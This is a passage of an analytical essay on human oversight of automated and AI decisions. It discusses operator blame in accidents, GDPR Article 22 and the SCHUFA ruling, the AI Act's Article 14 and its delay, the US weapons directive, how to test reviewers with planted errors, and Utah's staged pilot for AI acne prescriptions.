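One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators then shut off the emergency pumps because their instruments suggested there was too much water. Headlines blamed human error, although the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core and managers had put off dealing with a pipe that kept clogging.

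Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Except for the senior pilot, who was not at the controls, they had spent most of their careers monitoring automated flight. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots.

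In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the manufacturer's automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

Elish notes that automation has made flying much safer, and she doesn't conclude that it is bad. She also gives a counterexample in which the operators were not the main ones blamed. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and blame fell mostly on the manufacturer because the technicians couldn't have known that anything was wrong. If that comparison holds more widely, the reviewers most exposed to blame are those who see enough to look responsible but too little to act well, such as someone who approves a one-line request to delete a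 folder.

Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that people cannot do the oversight the policies expect. He concluded that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to algorithms that agencies should perhaps not use at all, create a false sense of security, and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability. He proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

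Under this approach, people judge which system to use instead of judging each case, so they have more time and can look at error rates. The approach would not help someone whose circumstances are new to the system, so it needs an appeal process. It also seems too slow for companies that update their models every few weeks.

### Better decisions and the right to decide

Most of these objections target the claim that people make better decisions than models. That claim is false where a model is more accurate than the available reviewers and works from the same information, and it will probably be false for more tasks each year. But people's right to decide doesn't depend on their deciding better. A patient may refuse a treatment that every doctor recommends, and a team may keep a dataset that nobody will ever open again.

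But that right belongs to particular people, in this case the owners of the dataset. A contractor who clicks through approval prompts all day doesn't have it unless the owners have granted it. If the contractor also knows less than the agent, neither authority nor knowledge is a reason to ask them.

People can also delegate a decision. If the owners tell the agent to delete anything with three clean log checks, it doesn't override them by doing so, although the instruction may be unwise. But people can delegate only decisions that are theirs to make. The organisers of a security exercise can let a model attack their own machines, but not those of a company with a similar name. Withdrawing permission also won't restore data that the agent has already permanently deleted, so there is more reason to confirm a permanent deletion than a move to a restorable bin.

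Respect for people's rights can support relying on a model instead of a human decision-maker, for example if a patient prefers a model that they know is more accurate than the physician on duty. The formal results on who should decide cannot settle this kind of question, because they treat authority only as a means to a higher payoff.

### What the law requires

European law recognises both kinds of claim. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The CJEU reads the article as a general prohibition, so it applies even if the person affected doesn't invoke it.

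There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, a company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. According to the court, a law that authorises automated decisions has to guarantee the same safeguards.

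The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 concerned what counts as a decision. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lenders decided. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that companies could otherwise avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them, leaving the applicant unable to get an explanation from either. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the conclusion depends on the German court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

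The same reasoning would presumably apply to a company that sells an AI system for screening job applicants, if employers reject nearly everyone the system marks down. Keeping a person in the process would then give little legal protection to an employer who always follows the system.

The EU's AI Act instead regulates the design of systems in areas that it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14* (European Commission, text as of July 2026), providers must build these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a modest requirement, since knowing about a bias does not remove it.

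Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement and border control.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Most systems already in use by those dates will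 be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The main American rule for weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, in its January 2023 version. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't set a fixed standard for "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike. But senior officials must review most weapons that can select and attack targets on their own, once before development and again before use. Some defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The review probably doesn't cover Maven, because Maven doesn't fire at targets itself.

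| Rule | What it covers | What people must be able to do | Must a person approve each decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with serious effects on a person | Intervene and reconsider when the person contests the decision | Yes, in effect, unless an exception applies |
| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | High-risk AI systems | Understand, override and stop the system | No, except two people for biometric matches |
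| Directive 3000.09 | US weapon systems with autonomous functions | Exercise "appropriate" judgement over the use of force | No, but officials review most autonomous weapons in advance |

An agent that clears out storage would normally fall outside all of these rules, so its owners have to set their own.

### What counts as real review

Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 require human review under Article 22 of the GDPR to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A reviewer who sees only the score or only the agent's summary would fail that test, as would one who has access to everything but only ten seconds per case.

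As with the approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, how often a reviewer overrules the model is a poor measure of how carefully they check. Planting known errors among the real cases is a better test. If a reviewer stops 25 of 50 planted harmful deletions, the true catch rate is probably between 36% and 64%. That whole range is well above the 20.4% at which asking becomes worthwhile in the dataset example, provided that the reviewer rarely refuses harmless deletions. An organisation that has never run such a test doesn't know whether its reviewers catch the model's errors or only take the blame for them.

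### Utah's acne prescriptions

A state-approved pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 shows how a regulator can reduce review in stages. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. In the new pilot, Nolla Health's AI system issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

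A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The short list of drugs probably does the most to keep patients safe. Like a shielded agent, which can take only permitted actions, the system can't prescribe a drug that isn't on the list, however high its confidence score. A patient who reacts badly to a cream can usually stop using it, so a review that comes a few days late can still help. The same review schedule would suit an agent that moves datasets to a restorable bin, but not one that deletes them permanently.

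Reviewing 100 or 500 prescriptions can rule out frequent errors but not rare ones. If the physician finds no serious error in the first 100, the true error rate is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. That assumes the physician notices every error, and if they notice only half, the limit is about 6%. After 500 prescriptions without an error, the limit would be 0.6% for a reviewer who misses nothing, but a harm that affects one patient in 1,000 would still have a 61% chance of not having appeared.

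The weekly sample then has to catch errors that the earlier stages missed and any introduced by a model update. Suppose the system writes 200 prescriptions a week, 1% of them are wrong and a physician checks 20. The sample contains at least one wrong prescription in about 18% of weeks, so it takes five or six weeks on average to find the first. By then, about 11 patients have received the wrong treatment. For an acne cream, quicker care may justify that risk, but the physician should not be held responsible for the ten or so wrong prescriptions that were not in the sample.
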